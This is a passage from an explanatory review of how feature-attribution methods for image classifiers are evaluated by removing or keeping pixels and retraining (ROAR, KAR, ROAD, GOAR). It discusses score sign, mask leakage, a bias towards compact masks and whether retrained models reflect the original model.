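| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 55.32 | 12.40 |
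| SmoothGrad-Squared of Integrated Gradients | 55.89 | 14.93 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of Guided Backprop | 49.32 | 5.21 |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 55.03 | 9.23 |
| VarGrad of Integrated Gradients | 55.21 | 16.43 |
| VarGrad of Guided Backprop | 47.76 | 5.20 |

SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients has the best KAR score in the table. A model retrained on only its top tenth of pixels reaches 65.36 per cent accuracy, almost as high as with the whole photograph. But a model retrained on its bottom tenth reaches 64.54 per cent, which makes it one of the two worst rankings on ROAR. VarGrad of Guided Backprop has the best ROAR score, 5.20 per cent, and the worst KAR score of the twelve attribution methods, 47.76 per cent, though that still beats both controls. The two benchmarks rank the twelve methods in nearly opposite order, with a rank correlation of about −0.90 between performance on KAR and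 performance on ROAR.

On ImageNet, some of the methods that rank best on ROAR do worse than random selection on KAR. Keeping the tenth of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient gives 63.25 per cent accuracy, slightly less than keeping a random tenth.

### What the sign does to a ranking

SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients produces a signed map, while VarGrad produces an unsigned one. If ten pixels have the signed scores 6, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2, −4 and −7, removing the top 90 per cent leaves only the pixel that scored −7, even though its score has the largest magnitude. Squaring the scores first would rank that pixel highest, so it would be removed and a pixel that scored 0 would remain.

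The 64.54 per cent in the table is therefore the accuracy a model can reach from the tenth of each photograph's pixels with the most negative scores. The 5.20 per cent comes from pixels whose scores hardly varied between noisy copies. ROAR tests something different in each case, although the procedure is the same.

Strongly negative pixels can be informative because a negative gradient may only mean that darkening the pixel would raise the class score, as with the dark ball on a bright background. Cai and colleagues add a less obvious reason involving evidence that two classes share.

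Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 photographs each, and a thick grey coat appears in 60 husky photographs, 90 wolf photographs and no others. Because the coat points more strongly to "wolf", suppose also that the maps for huskies give it negative scores and the maps for wolves give it high positive ones. ROAR deletes the coat from the wolf photographs and leaves it in the husky photographs. The share of photographs with the coat that show huskies rises from 40 to 100 per cent. The deletion therefore makes the coat a better clue to the label "husky" than it was in the original data, raising the mutual information between them from 0.09 to 0.23 bits.

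Cai and colleagues present this increase as a theorem, but their proof uses an approximation and the result does not always hold. For example, if there are only three classes, and the coat appears in 10 of 100 huskies, 95 of 100 wolves and none of the third class, the information about "husky" falls from 0.11 to 0.05 bits. The increase is certain if the coat is more common among huskies than in the rest of the dataset, which is easier to satisfy when there are many classes.

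A pixel can even receive a negative score for a class that it supports. Classifiers usually convert class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose that without some pixel the scores are 2 for husky and 1 for wolf. The probability of husky is then

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73$$

The pixel adds 0.5 to the husky score and 1 to the wolf score. The scores become 2.5 and 2, and the probability of husky falls to about 0.62. A map of the husky score would give this pixel a positive value, while a map of the husky probability would give it a negative one. If $a_k$ is the amount that a pixel adds to the score of class $k$, this happens to class $y$ when

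$$1 < e^{a_y} < \sum_{k \neq y} q_k\, e^{a_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$ without the pixel, given that the class is not $y$. In the example, 1.65 lies between 1 and 2.72. ROAR could leave such a pixel in the image, where a retrained model can use it. This particular mechanism affects only maps of the probability, but shared evidence can cause trouble for maps of the class score too.

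### Ranking by magnitude

Cai and colleagues propose a version of ROAR, written |ROAR|, that ranks pixels by the size of their scores and ignores the sign. Squaring the scores of a single map gives the same ranking, and in the earlier experiments it did only slightly better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient, by contrast, beat random removal by more than 50 points on ImageNet with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. The sign can therefore explain why plain methods did worse than random, but not most of SmoothGrad-Squared's lead. The one full-retraining figure that Cai and colleagues give for |ROAR| is also modest, an accuracy 6 per cent lower than for random removal.

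Concentration may explain some of the rest. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels, and Song and colleagues found that ROAR favours blurry masks. Concentration would also help explain the same methods' poor KAR scores, because a compact tenth of a photograph may show only a bird's wing, while a scattered tenth gives a rough view of the whole bird.

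More evidence that ranking by magnitude is not enough comes from Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. They combined the two benchmarks into one score:

$$\text{DiffROAR} = \text{accuracy with the top } k \text{ kept} - \text{accuracy with the bottom } k \text{ kept}$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the lower-ranked pixels were more useful. The researchers ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, so negative gradient values could not distort the order. Gradients from a small network trained on photographs of house numbers passed at every fraction of pixels tested. But gradients from ordinarily trained models could fail badly, while those from models trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the image passed consistently.

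To find out why, Shah and colleagues built images from two blocks, a digit that determined the class and a meaningless pattern, stacked in random order. The gradients of ordinary models highlighted both blocks, because the digit was at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. Ranking pixels by these gradients therefore mixes useful and useless pixels, whether or not the ranking takes the sign into account.

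For signed maps, the difference between top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels is harder to interpret. SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients scores only 0.82 points on Birdsnap by this formula, against 42.56 for VarGrad of Guided Backprop. SmoothGrad's score is low because its most negative pixels are nearly as useful as its top-ranked pixels, which have the best KAR score in the table.

### The replication by Cai and colleagues

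Cai and colleagues ran both benchmarks with full retraining on the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10 (photographs in ten classes). They used a different network for each dataset, deleted 90 per cent of the pixels and averaged the figures over five runs.

| Dataset (clean accuracy) | Benchmark | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (99.04) | ROAR | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
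| | KAR | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10 (94.43) | ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| | KAR | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL10 (80.91) | ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| | KAR | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

The clearest case is Integrated Gradients on STL10. Under ROAR, accuracy after retraining is 60.66 per cent, which is indistinguishable from the result of removing pixels at random. But a model retrained on only the tenth of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest reaches 71.99 per cent. The method had found useful pixels, but the ROAR result did not reflect this.

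MNIST examples from Cai and colleagues show how the negative pixels worsen ROAR scores. The negatively scored part of a 7 forms a 1, and the negatively scored part of a 9 forms a 4. A retrained model can learn that a fragment shaped like a 1 belongs to a 7, and Integrated Gradients has the worst ROAR score on that dataset.

On the two photographic datasets, however, keeping the bottom-ranked tenth of pixels gives slightly higher accuracy than keeping the top-ranked tenth for both the gradient and SmoothGrad. For SmoothGrad on STL10, for instance, the accuracies are 65.85% and 62.71%. If the sign of these scores usefully separated evidence for the class from evidence against it, the top tenth should have given higher accuracy. The sign therefore seems to be a poor guide to usefulness for these methods, even under KAR.

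### Is KAR a poor discriminator?

Hooker and colleagues judged KAR "a poor discriminator between estimators" because all the methods scored in a similar range. They inferred that finding pixels worth keeping is easier than finding pixels whose removal does the most damage. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed signed and unsigned maps. ROAR leaves strongly negative pixels in place when a map is signed but removes them when it is unsigned, so part of ROAR's wide range of scores may reflect how the methods treat sign rather than how good they are.

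As a check, the table uses the original results to show the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest accuracy when a tenth of each image remains. It gives this gap for all twelve methods together, then for the signed and unsigned methods separately.

| Dataset | Methods compared | Range under KAR | Range under ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | All twelve | 17.60 | 59.82 |
| | Six signed | 12.50 | 17.31 |
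| | Six unsigned | 8.13 | 11.23 |
| Food-101 | All twelve | 16.22 | 74.80 |
| | Six signed | 11.86 | 13.95 |
| | Six unsigned | 7.16 | 19.47 |

The reply is largely right, because most of ROAR's advantage disappears in a like-for-like comparison, although ROAR still separates the unsigned methods on Food-101 much more widely than KAR does. A wide range also has limited value, since a benchmark can separate methods clearly and still rank them in the wrong order.

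The difference in range also matters when the two scores are combined. Mundhenk and colleagues summed accuracies on ImageNet over five fractions and subtracted the ROAR total from the KAR total. Across the methods they compared, KAR totals ranged from 3.49 to 3.66 and ROAR totals from 2.12 to 3.58, so ROAR largely determined the combined ranking. Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, did well on both benchmarks, with a KAR total of 3.64 and a ROAR total of 2.27, so the reversal seen on Birdsnap is not inevitable.

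Cai and colleagues also favour KAR because it ranks Integrated Gradients first on all three of their datasets, as theory predicts. This assumes the theory is right, which the benchmark is supposed to test, so the ranking cannot also be evidence for the theory. When a fine-tuning variant of KAR that needs less computation later scored Integrated Gradients barely above random on an image transformer, the researchers attributed the result to Integrated Gradients rather than to the benchmark.

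The ranking is also less certain than Cai and colleagues suggest. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients leads SmoothGrad by 0.41 points, less than the variation between training runs. In Hooker and colleagues' KAR results, SmoothGrad of the gradient is ahead of Integrated Gradients on both Birdsnap (64.64 against 62.64) and Food-101 (83.30 against 82.35). The fill colour may contribute to this disagreement. Cai and colleagues filled deleted pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses to represent absence, which could favour that method. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline for the maps and the average colour for the fill.

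### A rival explanation

Mask leakage could produce the same reversal even if the sign had no effect. If the outline of the deleted area reveals the class, the retrained model's accuracy rises in both benchmarks, which improves a method's KAR score and worsens its ROAR score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing only the fill. When they used a fixed colour, SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods on ROAR and the best on KAR, as expected from the Birdsnap results. They then filled each deleted pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the outline much harder to see, and the same method came first on both benchmarks. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the benchmarks rose from −0.01 to 0.61. On Food-101 it rose from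 −0.26 to 0.26.

The fill does not change the sign of any score, so the sign alone cannot explain this improvement. Leakage does not explain everything either, since a correlation of 0.26 still leaves much disagreement. Even with the fixed fill, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad had no large lead on ROAR in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so its results may not fully apply to Birdsnap.

Cai and colleagues knew of this work but kept a fixed fill. They object that many attribution methods define a pixel's importance relative to a particular baseline, so using a different fill tests something other than what the map measures. The objection is reasonable, but it does not remove the leakage. They did not measure the leakage by training a model on the masks alone, so their results do not show how much of the 11-point difference between KAR and ROAR on STL10 came from the remaining pixels and how much from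 the outline around them.

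## Can a retraining score reflect the shape of the mask instead of the explanation?

Deleting pixels leaves a hole, and a retrained model can use the hole's outline to predict the image's class. Soon after ROAR appeared, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) noted in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the retrained model has extra cues, such as the positions of the missing pixels. Rong and colleagues later worked out the theory of this mask leakage and measured it.

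Their simplest example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map highlights the object, so ROAR covers the object with the fill colour. The patch of fill colour still shows which side the object was on, so the retrained model can classify every image correctly. Since ROAR counts high accuracy as failure, the correct map gets the worst possible score.

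Under KAR, the same leak can give a useless map a high score. For example, a method could ignore the content of the image and rank the top rows of pixels last for one class and the bottom rows last for the other. A retrained model could then identify the class from the position of the missing rows, so the method would get a perfect KAR score.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied explanation systems that learn to select a few features from which another model must predict the class. They proved that the choice of a single feature can encode the class if there are at least as many features as classes and the labels have no noise. With ten classes, the system could keep pixel 1 for the first class, pixel 2 for the second and so on, and the predicting model could tell the class from which pixel was kept, without using its value. Training favours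 this trick because it gives accurate predictions from very few features. Gradient-based methods are not trained this way, but their masks can still differ from class to class.

### Splitting the score into three parts

Let $M$ be the mask. Rong and colleagues split the information about the class $Y$ that remains in the altered image $X'_t$, for which retrained accuracy is a proxy, as follows (a vertical bar means "given"):

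$$\underbrace{I(X'_t;Y)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(Y;X'_t\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(Y;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(Y;M\mid X'_t)}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

Feature information is what the surviving pixel values reveal about the class beyond what the mask reveals, and the benchmark should measure this part. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is what the mask would still reveal about the class beyond what the altered image reveals. If the altered image clearly shows which pixels were removed, the mask adds nothing to it, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts towards the score.

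The left-or-right example shows the effect of the fill. Suppose both sides are equally common and the background holds no clue to the class.

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best retrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed colour, easy to see | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| Indistinguishable from the background | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |

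Both rows use the same map and mask. Changing only the fill moves the map's ROAR score from the worst possible to the best.

Accuracy is also only a loose guide to how much information about the class remains. For two equally common classes and $I$ bits of information, the best possible accuracy can lie anywhere from $(1+I)/2$ up to the value $p$ at which a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ has an uncertainty of $1-I$ bits. With half a bit, that range is 75 to 89 per cent. Accuracy is lowest when half the images identify the class with certainty and the other half carry no information about it, and highest when every image indicates the class with 89 per cent reliability. Two methods that each leave half a bit can therefore score up to 14 points apart.

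### How much the masks give away

To measure the information in the masks, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone. They used CIFAR-10 and eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the classifier reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for a classifier given the full images.

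This would be harmless if a retrained model could not detect the mask in the altered images. To check, they also trained a small network to classify each pixel as original or filled in. When the fill was a fixed colour, the network's error rate was almost zero, so the mitigator was also close to zero.

ROAR's own results for the same method are consistent with this. A retrained model scored 74.94 per cent after 10 per cent of the pixels were removed and 74.95 per cent after 50 per cent were removed. Accuracy would stay flat like this if the model classified images partly by the outline, although redundancy between neighbouring pixels could also produce a flat curve.

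Rong and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the pixel values play no important role in the evaluation. The experiment shows that the masks are nearly sufficient, but the pixels could still carry much of the same information. If a mask traces the outline of an aeroplane, the surviving pixels around it may show the same outline, and the identity counts this shared information as mask information.

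In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) used small logical puzzles to test whether leakage also occurs in data without recognisable outlines like those of objects in photographs. Each example is a string of 8 or 12 independent values. Some feed into AND, OR and XOR gates, which together determine the class, and the rest are irrelevant. The researchers scored the values with 12 attribution methods, kept the high-scoring values and retrained, for a total of 33,600 networks.

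Schwenke and Atzmueller then looked for examples that had identical relevant inputs after masking but that the retrained model still put in different classes, in agreement with the original model. The information separating these examples can only come from the irrelevant inputs, including which of them the mask had removed. Integrated Gradients and a few other methods rarely produced such cases on the simpler puzzles. On the hardest puzzle, where an XOR gate combined the others and each input could take four values, every method produced them consistently, and the researchers could not explain why.

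Their test may exaggerate the problem because it kept every input that scored above a threshold computed separately for each example, so the number of kept inputs could vary with the class. KAR prevents this by keeping a fixed fraction of inputs. For puzzles that ended in an AND or an OR gate, guessing the most likely value of the missing inputs would account for nearly all of the retrained models' surprising accuracy, without any information from the mask's shape.

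### ROAD: hiding the hole

Nobody can stop a good map from having a shape that depends on the class. The remedy that Rong and colleagues propose is to make the shape hard to see, using the noisy average of neighbours that brought ROAR and KAR closer together. In this average, the four neighbours that share an edge with the deleted pixel (the set $E$) count twice as much as the four diagonal ones (the set $D$):

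$$x = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e \in E} x_e + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{d \in D} x_d$$

The weights add up to 1. Where two deleted pixels touch, each appears in the other's equation, so all the equations are solved together. Suppose the surviving neighbours contribute 70 to one deleted pixel, $a$, and 80 to the deleted pixel beside it, $b$. Then $a = 70 + b/6$ and $b = 80 + a/6$, which gives $a \approx 85.7$ and $b \approx 94.3$. A little random noise is added so that a model can't identify filled pixels by their exact agreement with the formula. The fill is plausible because neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between pixels that share an edge and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours.

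Apart from the noise, the fill is calculated entirely from the surviving pixels, so it adds no information about the class and only blurs the outline of the hole. For SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients with half the pixels removed, using this fill instead of a fixed colour lowered retrained accuracy from 74.95 to 67.52 per cent. Most of that seven-point drop is probably due to class information that the shape of the mask had revealed under the fixed colour.

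Images filled in this way also look more like ordinary photographs, so Rong and colleagues asked whether retraining was still necessary. They ranked the eight methods with and without it and compared the rankings:

| Rankings compared (CIFAR-10) | Fixed colour | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first against least important first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
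| Retrained against not retrained, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained against not retrained, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The figures are rank correlations. Retraining hardly changed the ranking any more, so ROAD (Remove And Debias) omits it, which makes ROAD a deletion test with a better fill. Evaluating one method with ROAD took 33 seconds, about 1 per cent of the 3,903 seconds ROAR took on the same hardware.

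A generative network that fills in the missing pixels with realistic replacements hid the mask even better. But it added patterns to a dog's coat that were not in the photograph, and it introduced artefacts when most of the image was missing. A network that has learned what dogs look like might also restore information about the class that the deletion had removed.

The rankings in the table agree, but the accuracies behind them still differ a great deal. When half the pixels were removed according to SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients and filled in from their neighbours, a retrained model scored 67.52 per cent and the original model 45.63. With 90 per cent removed, they scored 60.37 and 24.55. The filled-in images are still unlike those the original model was trained on, which is the problem that retraining was meant to solve. ROAD works only if this mismatch lowers accuracy about equally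 for all attribution methods, as it seems to have done for these eight.

The results on Food-101 are more mixed. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed well (correlation 0.81 in both removal orders). But when Rong and colleagues compared the two removal orders without retraining, as ROAD does, the neighbour fill lowered the correlation from 0.32 to −0.03. They point out that the methods' curves lie close together on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be better at spotting irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Both points are fair, but the second makes it harder to treat the rise from −0.01 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10 as proof of success.

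Leakage is probably only part of the explanation for ROAR's most famous result, that several popular methods did worse than random deletion. It can worsen the scores of attribution methods but not of random deletion, because a random mask carries no information about the class. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (thumbnail images of clothes) and CIFAR-10, using the neighbour fill with retraining, and the attribution methods still did worse than random. A less likely explanation for their result is that the fill does not hide the masks well enough.

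### A bias towards compact holes

Leakage requires a mask whose shape depends on the class, but the geometry of a mask can change the score even if the mask contains no information about the class or the model. The random rectangle in section two does not depend on the class. With 90 per cent of each CUB-200 image removed, retrained accuracy was 5 per cent with this rectangle and 62 per cent with scattered random pixels.

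This is probably because neighbouring pixels are redundant. Removing a single pixel leaves eight neighbours that look much like it, while removing a rectangle removes the neighbours too. Song and colleagues suspected that ROAR would therefore reward any attribution map whose high scores lie close together, whether or not the map is faithful. They support this with a theorem, a counterexample and experiments in the 2026 version of their work, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML.

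The theorem applies a standard result called the data processing inequality: no processing of a message can add information about where the message came from. Let $A$ be an attribution map for an image $X$, and let $Z$ stand for everything on the model's side, namely the trained model and the choice of attribution method. Now process the map, for instance by blurring it, without looking at the image, the class or the model again. If $\tilde A$ is the processed map, then

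$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

For a given image, the blurred map holds no more information about the model than the original map. If ROAR rewarded only that information, blurring could never improve a score.

The counterexample shows that it can, even when the processing wipes out all the information about the model. Take images with two pixels, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The class is simply the value of the first pixel, $Y = X_1$. The map depends on $Z$, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability and has nothing to do with the image:

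- If $Z = 1$, the map is (2, 1), so pixel 1 ranks first.
- If $Z = 2$, the map is (1, 2), so pixel 2 ranks first.

The map reveals $Z$, so it holds 1 bit of information about the model's side. ROAR at 50 per cent removes one pixel by setting it to 0. Half the time it removes pixel 1, leaving $(0, X_2)$, which contains no information about the class. Otherwise it removes pixel 2, leaving $(X_1, 0)$, which still shows the class. The best retrained model reads the class from pixel 1. It is right whenever pixel 1 survives and half the time when it does not, so its overall accuracy is 75 per cent.

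Now replace each map by the sum of its two scores, and subtract a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the second entry:

$$\tilde A = (A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - \varepsilon) = (3,\; 3 - \varepsilon)$$

The result is the same for both values of $Z$, so the information about the model drops from 1 bit to 0. But pixel 1 now always ranks first, so ROAR always removes it. The retrained model receives only $X_2$, which is unrelated to the class. Its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, and the information left about the class falls from about 0.34 bits to 0. ROAR therefore gives its best possible score to a map that no longer depends on the model.

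The processing improves the ROAR score here only because it happens to favour the informative pixel. If Song and colleagues had subtracted $\varepsilon$ from the first entry instead, ROAR would always have removed pixel 2, and retrained accuracy would have risen to 100 per cent. The example proves that losing information about the model can improve a ROAR score, but not that it usually does. Experiments would be needed to show whether ordinary blurring has this effect on real photographs.

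### Blurring the maps

Song and colleagues processed the maps of several attribution methods, along with some baselines, in two ways. A Gaussian filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and max-pooling replaces each score with the highest one in the surrounding 3 by 3 square. They then ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, removing 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the pixels and averaging five runs each time. With three datasets, nine maps and three fractions, this gave 81 comparisons between a processed map and the original.

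| Benchmark | Gaussian filter improved the score | Max-pooling improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

If the processing made no difference, we would expect about 40 improvements in each cell. There is little doubt about the direction of the effect, even though the comparisons are not independent, since each map appears at three fractions, and some of the improvements were small. The largest came on CUB-200, which has the most detailed images.

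ROAD does not help, although it was designed to remove the influence of mask shape. A plausible reason is the way it fills holes. Averaging neighbouring pixels nearly restores the original image when the missing pixels are scattered, but produces only a smooth smear in the middle of a large hole. A compact hole therefore still destroys more of the picture, even though hiding its outline prevents leakage.

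To see whether smoothness also accounts for differences between methods, Song and colleagues measured the total variation of each mask, which counts how often a removed pixel lies next to a kept one. On a 4 by 4 grid with 8 pixels removed, a checkerboard has a total variation of 24, because all 24 neighbouring pairs differ. Removing the left half of the grid gives a total variation of only 4. They then fitted a straight line that predicts each method's ROAR accuracy from its total variation, without any blurring. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the differences in accuracy that the line accounts for:

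| Pixels removed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

So a number computed without using the model or the content of the photograph predicts most of the ROAR result. Each line is based on only about ten rankings, and a correlation cannot show the direction of causation. Objects are compact, so a method that correctly finds the object will tend to produce compact masks, and its good score may be justified.

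### Does blurring remove noise?

No direct reply to the blur result seems to have appeared, but *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to think that blurring can improve a map. The researchers found that gradient maps contain much fine-grained noise and traced a good deal of it to max-pooling layers. Such a layer passes on only the largest value in each small patch, so the gradient flows back to only that position, which produces a checkerboard pattern. An untrained network showed a similar pattern, so the pattern does not reflect what a network has learned. When the researchers filtered out the fine detail, the gradient predicted the network's response to small image changes almost as well as before.

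A better ROAR score after blurring is compatible with the data processing inequality. Suppose the true importance of four pixels in a row is (1, 1, 0, 0), and a noisy method returns (2.0, 0.2, 0.5, −0.4). Its top two pixels are the first and the third. Averaging the scores in pairs gives (1.1, 1.1, 0.05, 0.05), whose top two are correctly the first and the second. The averages hold no more information than the original scores, but they give a better ranking. An improvement after blurring is therefore not in itself a sign that the benchmark is wrong. Song and colleagues are still right that a better ROAR score does not prove that a map holds more information about the model, which is all they claim.

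On a standard image classifier, the filter raised the faithfulness score of the plain gradient from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37. The score of VarGrad, whose maps are already smooth, went from 0.36 to 0.35. Muzellec and colleagues calculated these scores without retraining, by inserting or deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring the change in the original model's output. They chose the filter strength that maximised the same score on different images. A test that favours compact masks, as ROAR does, would produce the same improvement, so these figures don't show whether the filtered maps are more faithful.

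Another metric, which Muzellec and colleagues call μFidelity, deletes random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the model's output matches the total importance of each set. On this metric, random maps with more fine detail scored higher than smoother random maps. Fine detail can therefore raise a map's score on one metric and lower it on another.

The random rectangle is the best evidence that part of the effect comes from the mask's shape alone, since a random rectangle contains no signal for blurring to recover. It is still unknown how much of the improvement in the 81 comparisons came from the mask's shape and how much from removing noise.

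### What this means for smooth and coarse maps

This bias most favours the methods with the smoothest maps. Grad-CAM's coarse maps, for example, produce masks made of large blobs. When Song and colleagues blurred these maps, the ROAR scores moved in no consistent direction, presumably because the maps were already smooth. Grad-CAM already has the advantage that blurring gives to other methods. Its lead over the plain gradient on ROAR therefore reflects both how well it locates the important region and how compact its masks are. A fairer comparison would blur the gradient's map until its masks were as smooth as Grad-CAM's.

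The same caution applies to SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the clear leaders on ImageNet. Poor scores for methods with ragged maps also call for caution, because a network may well rely on many scattered pixels, and a faithful map of it would be ragged and do badly on ROAR. Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend reporting total variation beside the score, but they do not want researchers to abandon the benchmark.

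Developers can also tune how they process a map to suit a benchmark, deliberately or not. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method takes the absolute values of maps from many layers of a network, rescales them, enlarges the small ones by interpolation and adds them all up. It had the best ROAR results of the methods they compared on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They say this processing suits ROAR and deletion tests. A version that kept the signs did worse on both, but was better at picking which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. A ROAR score therefore depends on both the method and its processing.

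Researchers still use ROAD as a safeguard against leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD results for a new variant of Integrated Gradients on three ImageNet classifiers. The variant scored best on all three when the least important pixels were removed first, but on only one when the most important were removed first. A bias towards compact holes would probably produce the opposite pattern, because compact holes do more damage, which counts against a method when the removed pixels are supposed to be unimportant. Smoothness therefore probably doesn't explain the variant's lead. Reporting both removal orders makes this check possible.

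### GOAR: moving the image instead of cutting holes

Park and colleagues' benchmark, first presented at a workshop in 2023, does not use masks. They object that ROAR removes each pixel completely or not at all, and so cannot distinguish between maps that give the same pixels different scores. Suppose two images from different classes differ by $(1, 2, \varepsilon)$ in their three pixels, where $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter. One attribution method returns (1, 2, 0), which matches the difference, and another swaps the first two scores and returns (2, 1, 0). The images remain distinguishable until ROAR has removed both of the first two pixels, in either order, so the methods tie.

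GOAR (Geometric Remove-and-Retrain) treats the map as a direction and moves the image along it. In the example, subtracting (1, 2, 0) from the second image turns it into the first, apart from $\varepsilon$, while subtracting (2, 1, 0) does not. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution map of each image.
2. Subtract a multiple of the map from the image.
3. Add some noise and let a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, turn the result back into a natural-looking image.
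4. Retrain, and count how many images the new model has misclassified at any strength of subtraction so far.

Step 3 is meant to prevent leakage, since a subtracted map can reveal the class just as a hole can. When Park and colleagues left the step out, the retrained models responded to grid-like patterns that the subtraction had left in the images, and every attribution method again did worse than random.

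Park and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, in which each example had 64 features that averaged +1 in one class and −1 in the other. They added increasing amounts of noise to a correct map. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level, while GOAR gave worse scores to noisier maps. However, the data put ROAR at a disadvantage, because with the random variation they used, any single feature is enough to identify the class about 97 per cent of the time. ROAR therefore could not detect a loss of information until nearly all the features had been removed.

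They also compared the benchmarks with OpenXAI, which checks attribution maps against the features that an interpretable model, such as a logistic regression, is known to use. On three tabular datasets, the drop in performance under GOAR correlated with the overlap between a method's top features and the true ones, at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.66. For ROAR the correlations were −0.75, −0.63 and −0.87, so methods closer to the truth tended to score worse.

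These figures may make GOAR look better than it is. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so a test that takes the coefficients as the truth favours gradients. GOAR probably favours them too, because moving an image against the gradient is the quickest way to lower its class score. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad scored best under GOAR in all the experiments on real data. A map that shows how much each pixel contributed to the class score measures something different, and GOAR may score it lower for that reason.

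Park and colleagues concede that deleting pixels is acceptable if the aim is only to rank pixels by importance. They also mention that projecting all of CIFAR-10 through the diffusion model adds three to four minutes on one graphics card to the retraining time, and that the diffusion model may fail to clean up smooth distortions. It will tend to erase the fine-grained part of a subtracted map as if it were noise and leave the smooth part in the image, so GOAR's scores, too, could depend on whether a map is smooth or ragged.

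## Does a retrained model tell us anything about the original model?

An attribution map explains the original model, but ROAR and KAR measure the accuracy of a different, retrained model. The retrained model may rely on features that the original did not use, so its accuracy may not show whether the map was faithful to the original.

Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained and original models differ, but defend ROAR by interpreting each possible result of a deletion. If accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted features were very likely informative to the original model, which counts in favour of the attribution map. If accuracy does not drop, either the features were useless to the model and the map's poor score is correct, or the same information is still present elsewhere in the input.

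The first part of this defence is sound. If the original model had ignored every deleted feature, it would give the same answers on the altered inputs as on the clean ones, and retraining should be able to find a model about as good. A large drop in accuracy therefore shows that the original used at least some of the deleted features, but not which ones. Removing a large random rectangle also causes a large drop, because it almost certainly covers something the model used.

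Redundancy is the harder case. Hooker and colleagues admit that it can make ROAR fail for a decision stump, a very simple classifier that ignores some of its inputs, so that a random ranking appears to beat the best possible one. For example, there might be two identical features, either of which reveals the class, and a stump that reads only one. Under the best ranking, ROAR deletes that feature from every example, but a new stump reads the intact copy and is always right. Under a random ranking, ROAR deletes the first copy from half the examples and the second copy from the rest. Whichever copy the new stump reads is then missing half the time, so accuracy falls to 75 per cent and ROAR rates the random ranking as better.

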